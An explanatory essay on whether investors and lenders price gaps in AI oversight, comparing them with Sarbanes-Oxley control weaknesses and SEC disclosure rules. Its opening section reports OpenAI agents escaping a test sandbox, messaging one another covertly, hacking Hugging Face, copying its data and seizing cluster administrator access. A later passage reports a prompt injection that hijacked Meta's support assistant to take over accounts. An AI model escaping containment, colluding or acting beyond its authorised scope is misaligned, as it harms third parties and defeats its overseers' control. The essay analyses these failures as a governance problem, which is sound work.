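# Will capital markets price deficiencies in AI oversight?

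## The question, and what internal control weaknesses are

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software, accounts or other systems with limited human direction. OpenAI had given the agents a series of hard hacking exercises in a test environment it believed was closed off from the internet. The agents got out, looked for the answers to the exercises, and copied private data from Hugging Face's servers, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

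Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models behind the intrusion were its own. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though its chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

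According to OpenAI's fuller account of August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the events began in May, when agents in training started leaving messages for one another on an internal server, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. One team had noticed some of this activity by late May, but the managers who handled an outage on the same server in early July did not know about the message board or its significance, and testing resumed. On July 19, the day OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm, agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather than the one or two previously supposed,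 according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The direct harm disclosed by either company was modest. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. At first, OpenAI mostly lost time. It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls. Lawsuits came later. The company called the episode a "warning shot".

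AI oversight failed. It consists of the permissions, monitoring, testing, records and human review by which an organisation keeps its AI systems within their intended limits. An oversight deficiency is a gap in AI oversight that leaves a reasonable possibility of serious harm going unprevented or unnoticed, though no law yet defines the term. OpenAI had such gaps for about two months before any outsider could have known. Which outsiders would have charged the company for them if they had known? Shareholders might have paid less for its shares, a lender might have asked for more interest, an acquirer might have offered a lower price, and an auditor or insurer might have raised its fee. If those charges were large enough, companies would have a reason to buy assurance, in which an independent party examines a claim or system against stated criteria and issues a report that others can rely on.

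There is little evidence so far on whether capital markets price deficiencies in AI oversight, but there is a good deal on weaknesses in financial controls, because US companies have had to disclose serious ones since the early 2000s. Researchers have measured what happened to the companies that disclosed them.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley rules

Any sizeable company has routines for keeping its accounts accurate, such as having two people approve a large payment or checking the ledger against the bank statement every month. These routines make up its internal control over financial reporting, which gives reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. Investors paid little attention to these controls until the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, including those at Enron and WorldCom. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, a May 2026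 rule proposal from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, recounts the restated accounts, bankruptcies and heavy shareholder losses that preceded the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors. The PCAOB's standard for auditing these controls, *AS 2201*, ranks failures by severity.

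The least severe category is the control deficiency, in which a control's design or operation does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. The design is deficient if a necessary check doesn't exist, or if it would miss the error even when performed perfectly. The operation is deficient if the person responsible for a sound check skips it, or lacks the authority or skill to do it properly. A significant deficiency is more severe, and important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement of its accounts in time. Information is legally material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

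The severity of a deficiency depends on how likely it is to let a misstatement through and how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, since superseded, contained examples showing how severity depends on circumstances. In one, a company's units trade with each other, and staff do not reconcile the accounts between them on time. If the transfers are small and routine, and managers investigate large differences anyway, the lapse is a significant deficiency. If the transactions are often material, past differences have also been material, and no other control makes up for the failure, the same lapse is a material weakness.

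Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify personally, in every quarterly and annual report, that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue statement. They must also certify that they are responsible for internal controls, have recently evaluated them, and have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any significant deficiencies. The SEC's rule under this section extends slightly beyond the accounts. According to *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, a summary by GAO, Congress's audit agency, companies must also maintain and regularly evaluate "disclosure controls", the procedures for recording reportable information and passing it to the people who write the reports.

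Section 404(a) also requires management to report each year on whether the company's controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of the financial year. Management cannot call them effective if there is even one material weakness. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to examine the controls and give its own opinion. If the auditor finds a material weakness, it must issue an adverse opinion. If management left the weakness out of its report, the auditor must say so in its own report and describe the weakness. An auditor cannot give an opinion if the company has restricted its work.

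Investors therefore see material weaknesses, the most severe category, but very little about less severe deficiencies. Auditors report significant deficiencies to the audit committee in writing but do not publish them. In 2011, SEC staff found strong evidence that auditor involvement makes control disclosures more reliable, and the SEC accepts that auditors sometimes catch a material weakness that managers had missed or classified as less severe. Even so, many companies with weaknesses fail to report them until their accounts are already wrong.

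The auditor's opinion is expensive, and Congress and the SEC have exempted smaller companies from it (though not from management's own report). The exemptions depend mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Companies with a float under $75 million are exempt, and so are companies with a float under $700 million if their annual revenue is below $100 million. "Emerging growth companies" are also exempt. A company can keep that status for five years after it first sells shares to the public if its revenue stays below $1.235 billion and its float does not make it a large filer. According to SEC figures for 2024, the opinion is compulsory for about 46% of companies, which account for more than 99% of total public float.

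That coverage may shrink. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* reports that the SEC's proposal would exempt every company with a float below $2 billion. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* gives the SEC's estimate that 80.8% of companies, with 6.5% of the float, would then be exempt. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that the same companies could also drop risk factors from their periodic reports. Risk factors are warnings of material risks that US securities rules require in a company's filings, and they are one of the few places where a company now has to write about AI risk. The proposal would also lengthen the time a company must have been reporting before it could be required to get an auditor's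 opinion. For AI, this could matter more than the $2 billion threshold, because a developer could list at an enormous valuation and still wait longer than it would today for its first such opinion. A developer that raises its money privately and does not report to the SEC has none of these duties.

### What it means to price a weakness

Capital markets price a deficiency when they give a company that has it worse financial terms than an otherwise identical company without it. Investors may expect to receive less cash, they may require a higher return, or the company may get worse contract terms.

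A toy valuation separates the first two. Suppose shareholders expect a company to pay them *C* dollars per share every year, forever, and require a yearly return of *r*. A share is then worth

*P* = *C* / *r*.

With *C* at $5 and *r* at 10%, the share is worth $50. If investors expect a weakness to cost the company 10 cents per share every year in wasted spending or legal bills, *C* falls to $4.90 and the share to $49. If they instead keep their forecast but require a 10.5% return because the company now looks riskier, the share falls to about $47.60, which is more than twice as large a drop.

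That required return, expressed as a yearly rate, is the company's cost of equity. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it, for instance from share prices and profit forecasts. In standard finance theory, it rises only for risks that shareholders cannot avoid by owning many different shares. One company's sloppy oversight would then mostly affect the cash it is expected to generate, rather than its cost of equity. But if thousands of companies run agents built on the same few models, one flaw could hit a large part of a portfolio at once, and owning many different shares would not help much.

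Lenders charge mainly through the loan spread, the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). An extra 25 basis points on a $500 million loan costs the borrower $1.25 million a year. A lender can also keep the same rate but ask for collateral, a shorter loan or a tighter covenant (a promise whose breach gives the lender rights, such as demanding early repayment). Similarly, an acquirer might hold back part of the purchase price until it is sure that no hidden losses will surface. A study that measures only interest rates or headline prices will miss these changes in terms.

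The usual measure for shares is the abnormal return, the part of a share's return that movements in the market or other common factors do not explain. If a share that normally moves in step with the market falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is minus 2%. The measure captures only surprise, so when a company admits to a weakness and its shares barely move, investors may not care, or they may have guessed long before and already marked the shares down. The abnormal return on the day cannot distinguish between these cases, which is one reason to look at loans, fees and deals as well.

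### Four conditions

Whichever route the charge takes, it depends on four conditions:

1. Investors can see the deficiency.
2. They can compare it across companies.
3. They expect it to cost the company money.
4. They and the company cannot pass the loss to someone else.

Seeing a deficiency is different from seeing an accident. After July 21 anyone could read about the break-in at Hugging Face, but the gaps that allowed it had existed since May, and published accounts kept changing for another five weeks. Even after OpenAI's report and the independent one were out, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed. If investors only ever see accidents, they will penalize companies that were unlucky but not those with equally poor oversight that haven't yet had an accident.

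The Sarbanes-Oxley system makes companies easy to compare. They use one definition of a material weakness and report on it every year, and the larger companies' auditors all work to the same standard. A lender can therefore sort thousands of borrowers into those that report a weakness and those that don't. If AI oversight has no equivalent system, investors who suspect that many companies oversee their agents badly, but can't tell which, can only discount all of them a little. That gives no company a reason to improve, because one that spends money on better oversight gets the same discount as the rest.

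Harm to other people affects a company's price only to the extent that it also hurts the company, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or delay. In July, Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock to deal with a problem that OpenAI's agents had caused. Investors in OpenAI had reason to care about its delayed training runs, but they had reason to care about Hugging Face's costs only if they expected OpenAI to end up paying them.

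A company that does have to pay for damage may be able to pass the cost on, most obviously through insurance. A contract can also shift the cost, if a software supplier agrees to cover its customers' losses or, as more often suits the supplier, refuses to. Limited liability shifts the largest losses automatically, since shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. For example, if a company worth $10 billion has agents with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. The shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 million of that, and the remaining $90 million or more falls on whoever is harmed. Share prices are therefore least able to reflect the risk of a rare but very large loss (tail risk), however well informed investors are.

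Each of these conditions can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and a strong one may not help if another is weak. For example, even perfect disclosure of a deficiency should not move a company's share price if the deficiency will never cost the company anything.

### How close the comparison is

Some AI oversight is already financial control. The PCAOB definition of internal control over financial reporting includes preventing or promptly detecting unauthorised use or disposal of a company's assets that could materially affect its accounts. If an agent can make payments or post entries in the ledger, the limits on what it may do are financial controls, and a bad enough gap in them is a material weakness under existing law. The July incident falls outside this category, because breaking into somebody else's servers does not misstate the company's accounts. A company could have such an incident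 and truthfully report effective financial controls in the same year.

Elsewhere it is an analogy, and a fairly good one for the logic of deficiencies. The distinction between design and operation fits the July events reasonably well. The environment let agents reach the internet through an internal server, which was a design flaw. Staff saw warning signs in May, but what they knew never reached the people running the July response. That looks more like a failure of operation, similar to those that disclosure controls exist to prevent. Grading severity by what could happen also carries over, as does the rule that auditors may not infer that a control works from the absence of misstatements and have to test the control itself. By the same reasoning, a company whose agents have never caused trouble has not shown that its oversight is sound. Accountants have also long known that employees can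 commit fraud by colluding to defeat controls, and the agents in July similarly got as far as they did partly by pooling what each had discovered.

The analogy is weakest on what counts as an error. Accounts have an agreed standard of correctness, which in the United States is generally accepted accounting principles. A misstatement is a departure from that standard, measured in money. People argue about hard cases, but two competent auditors looking at the same ledger will mostly agree. AI behaviour mostly has no such standard. OpenAI's agents were supposed to hack, but they hacked systems they should not have, and some of them produced reasoning about whether Hugging Face was within scope before going ahead. Each company sets the limits for its own agents, so one with loose limits will record fewer breaches than a stricter competitor with identical agents. An investor who compared the two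 on reported breaches would wrongly penalize the stricter company.

The potential damage from a weakness in AI oversight is also harder to estimate. An account can generally be overstated by no more than the amount recorded in it, which gives an auditor a starting point. There is no similar limit on the damage from an agent with access to other people's systems. Fixes may not last, either. A company that fixes its bank reconciliations can expect them to stay fixed for a while, but the researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A clean opinion dated December 31 could be out of date by spring if the company has switched to a new model.

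METR's investigation was about the closest thing to an outside audit of the July incident. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, looking mostly at events between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI redacted parts of their report, though METR said it had noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The Decoder reported that METR wants much more access in future incidents: the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and searches of the training data. A financial auditor without equivalent access to a company's ledgers would have to decline to give an opinion.

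## How weaknesses come to light, in financial controls and in AI systems

After the Sarbanes-Oxley rules took effect, investors could see hundreds of material weaknesses. In the financial year 2004, the first in which auditors had to give an opinion on financial controls, they found controls ineffective at 450 companies, or 15.8% of those they examined, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023). The rate fell every year to 3.5% in 2010 and had risen to 7.6% (257 companies) by 2022. For financial years ending by June 2025, 238 of 3,307 annual reports, or 7%, disclosed material weaknesses, according to KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026).

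Small companies, which do not need an auditor's opinion on their controls, report far more weaknesses. In 2022, managers at 1,477 of them (39.9%) called their own controls ineffective. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures* shows that the gap persisted in fiscal 2025, with rates of 3.8% for the largest class of company and 37.3% for the smallest. Usually the company has too few trained accountants, and hiring more costs money, so the weakness stays. In 2025, 76% of managers' adverse reports were repeats, so an investor reading one had often read much the same thing the year before.

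Companies reporting on their controls for the first time have been about three times as likely as others to find them ineffective, by Audit Analytics' count. If anyone started examining AI oversight the same way, they would probably find a lot of deficiencies in the first year or two, including at companies that believe they have none.

Some of those deficiencies may already be turning up in financial audits. Among companies with material weaknesses, the share citing problems with information technology, software, security or access rose from 31% in 2021 to 58% in 2025, according to KPMG. In most of the systems failures, staff had access rights they should not have had, or nobody had closed the accounts of people who had left. Companies now give AI agents access rights too, so auditors have to check those.

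### Why weaknesses go unreported

These counts include only the weaknesses that companies reported. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) looked for unreported weaknesses by studying companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors they could link to a control weakness that existed at the time. Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied the original accounts. The others had told investors that their controls were effective, and so had their auditors.

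The share of companies with weaknesses that reported them also shrank over time, so the fall in the rate of reported weaknesses after 2004 is not good evidence that controls improved. Larger companies, clients of the largest audit firms, and companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work were less likely to report a weakness they had. Companies in poor financial health, or with a new auditor or new managers, were more likely to report. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to, which could limit how well capital markets discipline weak controls. A company about to borrow or sell shares has the most to lose from worse terms, so if investors and lenders penalize reported weaknesses, they also give it a reason not to report them.

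Every company in the sample had made an error big enough to require a restatement, so the 32.4% may not hold for weaknesses that never led to one. Restatements are still a sensible place to look for weak controls. GAO reviewed a sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 and found that 41 of the 56 companies exempt from the auditor's opinion cited ineffective financial controls, though the sample was too small and unrepresentative to generalise from.

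What happened to the companies that did warn investors? Rice, Weber and a third accounting researcher, Biyu Wu, followed 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not, though 314 of the 525 admitted to one when they restated. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, which summarises the 2015 paper, the companies that had warned fared no better afterwards on any measure, and mostly fared worse:

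| After the restatement | How much more likely at companies that had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | about 6% |
| Shareholder class action | 5 to 10% |
| Chief executive or finance chief replaced within a year | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |

The pattern held after the comparison allowed for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction to the restatement, so it does not seem to arise from these companies having bigger problems. It held even where there was evidence of deliberate misreporting. Rice, Weber and Wu think the reason is that a company that has reported a weakness cannot plausibly say later that it did not know.

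The resulting incentive is easy to write down. Suppose a manager knows of a weakness. Reporting it costs the company *c* at once, in a lower share price or a dearer loan. With probability *p* the accounts turn out to be wrong anyway, and the earlier report then adds *e* to the penalties. If the manager says nothing, the company pays an extra penalty *s* only if the accounts turn out to be wrong and someone then proves, with probability *q*, that the manager knew. Silence is cheaper whenever

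*c* + *pe* > *pqs*.

Rice, Weber and Wu found that *e* was above zero and found no evidence that companies faced any extra penalty for having failed to report weaknesses.

The formula leaves out one benefit of reporting: it puts pressure on the company to fix the weakness, which lowers *p*. Companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate are missing from the sample, and they may be the ones that benefited from reporting. Deliberate concealment is also risky. Daniel Goelzer, a former acting chairman of the PCAOB, warned in Global Compliance News that the SEC would quite likely take action against individuals if it found that they had knowingly withheld a material weakness. So *q* may be low, but *s* could be very high for the people involved.

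However, a manager who never looked for the weakness has little to fear from either side of the formula. The same problem applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. A company that tests its agents thoroughly will accumulate more written evidence of what they can do wrong than a competitor that tests lightly, and a plaintiff can use that evidence after an accident.

Even so, the weaknesses that companies do report are informative. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017) describes a later study that found auditors' reports on controls gave advance warning of corporate fraud. The problem is mostly with clean reports, because so many companies with weaknesses received them.

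### What companies must disclose about AI

US securities law requires no equivalent report on AI oversight. Investors mainly get risk factors, which Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires in annual reports (Form 10-K). Each company decides which risks are material.

To decide whether a possible event is material, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude. If a company's AI agents have a 1% chance each year of causing it a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $5 million a year. That is serious for a company that earns $50 million a year but negligible for one that earns $50 billion. Equally poor oversight of the same agents could therefore be material at the smaller company but not at the larger one.

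The SEC has declined to write disclosure rules specific to AI and relies on materiality instead, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which cites December 2025 remarks by the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. This is defensible because a general standard does not go out of date when the technology changes, and compulsory AI topics would produce a lot of text from companies for which AI hardly matters. The SEC has also fined several companies for "AI-washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about their AI, and its 2024 review of filings asked for risks specific to the company, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). But a company that says nothing about its AI oversight is unlikely to be fined for making false claims about it.

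Companies have nevertheless quickly started writing about AI risk. *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), a study by the business research group The Conference Board, found that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by August 2025. Vien (2025), reporting on the same study, gives 58% for 2024. By December 2025 the share had reached 83%, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*. Smaller companies are some way behind. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 US companies and found that the share mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

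Most of this text contains little detail. Companies wrote an average of 2.7 sentences on AI risk in 2024, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that many of the disclosures were generic or gave no detail on what the company was doing about the risk. About a quarter of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some of them may have been exposed to other people's AI, but others were probably copying their peers. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) acknowledges that lawyers draft risk factors defensively and often consider what competitors have written.

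Jaworski and Sutton (2026) provide the best measurement of how thin the text is. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, they used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 UK listed companies. The share of reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. They then graded the passages as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A warning that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business is boilerplate. A passage that names a particular area, such as compliance with AI regulation, is moderate. A substantive passage describes a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets, e.g. the money a company has set aside to bring three particular systems into line with the EU AI Act by a given date. Only 4.3% of all 2025 reports reached that level. Most of the others that mentioned AI risk were moderate, so investors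 could usually learn which area worried the company but not what it had done about it.

The grading is rough, because the line between moderate and substantive is a matter of judgement and only one person labelled the passages used to check the model. But the number of reports that mentioned risk more than tripled from 2023 to 2025, while the share of them that were substantive stayed at about 10%. Jaworski and Sutton suggest several explanations, including that boards do not yet have much to report and that specific statements expose companies to lawsuits, which would be the same problem Rice, Weber and Wu identified.

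Companies disclose their oversight of AI even less often than its risks. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) reports that only 245 of more than 3,000 US companies disclosed any board oversight of AI in their proxy statements, the documents companies send out before shareholder meetings. The count comes from a review by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. Bundschuh and Fassbach cite figures from Glass Lewis, a competitor of ISS, showing that 28% of the hundred largest companies had an AI policy with board-level oversight. Even where a board committee is responsible for AI, the company may have no working limits on what an agent can do.

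### Warnings compared with incidents

A vague risk factor can still be useful if the companies that warn of a kind of harm are the ones that later cause it. Allmendinger and colleagues tested something close to this in November 2026. They collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded in three public databases between January 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved.

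Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to warnings by sorting both into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. The types include discrimination, security vulnerabilities, and false or misleading information. A search for similar wording would have found almost nothing, because nobody can describe an accident before it happens. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice and its owner's latest filings had warned of that type of harm, the incident counted as previously disclosed. Where several companies shared responsibility, a warning from one was enough. The researchers then checked the company's next periodic filing and any filings it had made about the incident.

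Language models sorted the incidents, and people checked samples. On 100 incidents, the main model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most incidents dropped out at this stage, because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the SEC. Another 329 lacked a usable filing on one side or the other. The remaining 1,901 fell out as follows:

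| | Company had warned of the risk type | Company had not |
|---|---|---|
| Risk type in the next filing, or incident reported | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Neither | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

So for half the incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk either before or after. Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which cover malfunctions, errors and attacks, but for 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media or the concentration of power. In 2024, for example, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent, did not warn investors of this kind of risk before or after the change.

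That is roughly what one would expect if companies disclose the harms that could cost them money. A customer whose data leaks can sue or leave, while the readers of a struggling Turkish newspaper have no obvious claim on Alphabet. The study had no data on costs, so companies may also have failed to disclose some expensive harms. The result is mildly encouraging for AI oversight, because an agent that exceeds its permissions would usually count as a system failure, the group with better disclosure.

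Coverage has also improved. The share of incidents of a type that companies had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the number of such incidents hardly changed, staying between about 25 and 35 a quarter. The share fell because many more incidents now happen in categories that companies already warn about.

Companies rarely began warning about AI risks because of their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk. The company had experienced an incident of that type in the previous year in only 6% of these cases. Of the 972 disclosures, 94% came in 2023 or later, and more than 25% came in one quarter in early 2024, during the first full season of annual reports after ChatGPT's release. Companies seem to have started warning about AI because so many people were talking about it. An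 investor can learn from these disclosures that AI risks in general have risen, which they presumably knew, but not much about which companies are badly run.

Even the 50% coverage is an upper bound on what investors could have learned, because matching by type is lenient. In January 2023, for instance, Microsoft's filing warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed". When its Bing chatbot began making things up in long conversations, that sentence was enough for a match. In a check of 94 matched incidents, the warning did describe the right kind of harm in 89, but in almost half of the valid matches it was a general sentence of this sort or referred to a different system. A stricter comparison of the text could only have lowered the coverage. (A looser one would have raised it. If a warning about any AI harm at all had counted, 26% of incidents would still have gone undisclosed.)

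Tesla is the main exception to the vagueness. Before 93% of its incidents, it had warned of that type of incident, and its filings describe crashes involving its driver-assistance system fairly plainly. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72. One explanation is that both companies are so large that no single AI failure would matter to a reasonable investor. If so, the companies with the widest reach will have the least to disclose. Companies had warned beforehand of 58% of the incidents in which they had supplied the system, but only 24% of those in which they had used someone else's. Most companies that run AI agents will be using someone else's system.

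Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. In another 23, about 1%, they revised their risk factor to refer to what had happened. Allmendinger and colleagues report that a separate study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), traced AI incidents into SEC filings and found specific disclosure for 1.3% of them. The British figures are, if anything, lower. After checking by hand, Jaworski and Sutton found descriptions of actual AI-caused incidents in only four of their 9,821 annual reports.

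A 2026 case shows how little investors may learn from a covered incident. In January, Meta's annual report warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". (Prompt injection means slipping instructions to a model in the text it reads.) In April, attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, then reset the passwords and took over the accounts. The stolen accounts included the former Obama White House account and that of the retailer Sephora. A careful reader of the January report would have known that Meta was concerned about this type of risk, but not that an assistant with the power to reset passwords lacked an adequate identity check. Meta's next filing revised the warning but added nothing about the attack.

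The law partly explains the silence. In *Macquarie* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the disclosure, though the SEC can still enforce those rules. A company is in more legal danger if it describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. The SEC has settled charges of this kind with Altaba (formerly Yahoo), Facebook and the publisher Pearson, and Facebook paid $100 million. One federal appeals court let investors pursue similar claims against Facebook, other courts take a narrower view, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the question. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safest to leave an AI incident out, or to cover it with a sentence general enough to be true whatever happens.

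All of these figures also leave out private companies. OpenAI files no annual reports with the SEC, so the study had to exclude it, even though it has more incidents in the databases than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The databases also rely on press coverage, so they would miss any deficiency that has not yet led to a newsworthy accident.

### The cybersecurity rule as a model

Cybersecurity went through the same stages earlier. At first, companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. In 2011, the SEC's staff published guidance on disclosing such risks. More companies then added warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the warnings became less informative about which companies would suffer breaches, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite.

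In 2023 the SEC adopted a stricter rule that requires companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They report it under a new Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form used to announce important events between regular reports. Item 106 of Regulation S-K also requires them to describe every year how they manage cyber risk and how the board and management oversee it. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, judge that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". They say that companies now report incidents faster and in a more comparable form, and appear to be putting more resources into the problem.

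They propose to copy it for AI. Form 8-K would get an item for material AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, or the sudden loss of a supplier's model that a product depends on. An incident's effect on the business, rather than any property of the AI, would trigger disclosure. The annual report would get a standing section on how the company uses AI, who is accountable for it, how the company tests and monitors its systems, and which suppliers it relies on. Standard electronic tags would let analysts compare companies.

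Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. About two-thirds were positive in tone, and most concerned deals or financial results. They rarely mentioned safety. Companies also tended to report AI news under a voluntary catch-all item, which suggests they were unsure where it belonged.

The proposal would help with comparability, which AI disclosure badly lacks, but it would do less about the other obstacles. The company would still decide what is material, and Bundschuh and Fassbach, an insurance broker and a lawyer who specialises in directors' liability, expect that decision to be harder for AI than it was for cybersecurity. A break-in is a recognisable event, whereas a language model makes errors all the time and it isn't clear when a known error becomes material. Four days is also a short time in which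 to file. A filing made in the first week after the Hugging Face break-in would have missed most of what mattered about OpenAI's oversight.

A more basic objection is that an incident report arrives after the incident. OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another in May, but this didn't affect customers or revenue. If OpenAI had been a listed company and the proposed rule had been in force, it would probably have had nothing to file until July. The annual section comes closer to what an investor interested in AI oversight would want, because it would describe the controls. But a company can describe its monitoring at length without having to say whether it works.

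Strauss and colleagues concede that the rule would not apply to private developers, so they also propose changing which companies have to file. Before 2012, a company with 500 shareholders of record generally had to start reporting to the SEC. The 2012 JOBS Act raised the threshold to 2,000 (or 500 who are not wealthy or experienced enough to count as accredited investors) and excluded employees paid in shares. A special purpose vehicle, which pools money from many investors, counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the investors behind such vehicles and cap the amount a company can raise privately, perhaps at $1 billion over its lifetime. Of all their proposals, this would bring in the most important companies, but it is also the least likely to happen soon. It would disrupt how the technology industry raises money, and an SEC that has declined to write AI disclosure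 rules is unlikely to lead the effort.

### A warning and an audited finding

A company that discloses a risk factor warns only that something may go wrong, whereas an auditor who issues an adverse opinion has tested a particular company's controls and judged that they were deficient on a particular date. The difference matters for pricing because only the adverse opinion distinguishes one company from another.

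Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 companies have seriously deficient AI oversight, and that 83% of companies warn about AI regardless of the quality of their oversight. A company that issues a warning still has a 10% chance of being deficient. Now suppose that auditors examine all 1,000. They catch 32 of the 100 deficient companies, about the rate that Rice and Weber found for financial controls, and wrongly fault 18 (2%) of the 900 sound ones. Of the 50 companies with adverse opinions, 64% are deficient, compared with about 7% of the 950 with clean opinions. Even after a fairly poor audit, lenders would therefore have good reason to charge a company more for an adverse opinion, but a clean opinion would justify only a small discount.

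For financial years starting in 2026, Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code requires boards to declare whether their material internal controls have operated effectively. Jaworski and Sutton think it may push companies towards more concrete statements about controls over AI. Such a declaration describes the current state of the controls, so it can be false in a way that a warning can't. But it comes from the board rather than an outside examiner, and American experience with financial controls suggests that boards and managers will fail to find or report many weaknesses.

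Admitting a deficiency also invites worse terms from investors and, if Rice, Weber and Wu are right, heavier penalties later. Adding a risk factor, by contrast, is cheap and gives the company something to cite in its defence if shareholders sue. The company also has little reason to remove the warning. After it fixes one agent's permissions, its other agents may still fail, and any claim that the risk has gone would have to be accurate. The same warning can therefore appear in the annual report before the company finds the problem, while it is fixing it, and for years afterwards.

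## How shareholders priced disclosed control weaknesses

In the first years of the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, shares fell by about 2% on average when companies disclosed weak financial controls in unaudited reports under Section 302. Audited reports of weaknesses under Section 404 hardly moved prices, although they should have been more credible. Researchers disagree about whether shareholders then required a higher return from companies with weaknesses. The incentive to avoid weaknesses depends heavily on the answer, because most companies can tolerate a one-off fall of 2%, but a lasting rise in the cost of equity can take a tenth or more off a company's value.

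### How an event study works

To measure the reaction to an announcement, a researcher first lists the dates on which companies made announcements of that kind. For each company, the researcher uses an earlier period to estimate how the share's daily return *R* usually moves with the market's return *M*. The abnormal return on any day around the announcement is then

*R* − (*a* + *bM*),

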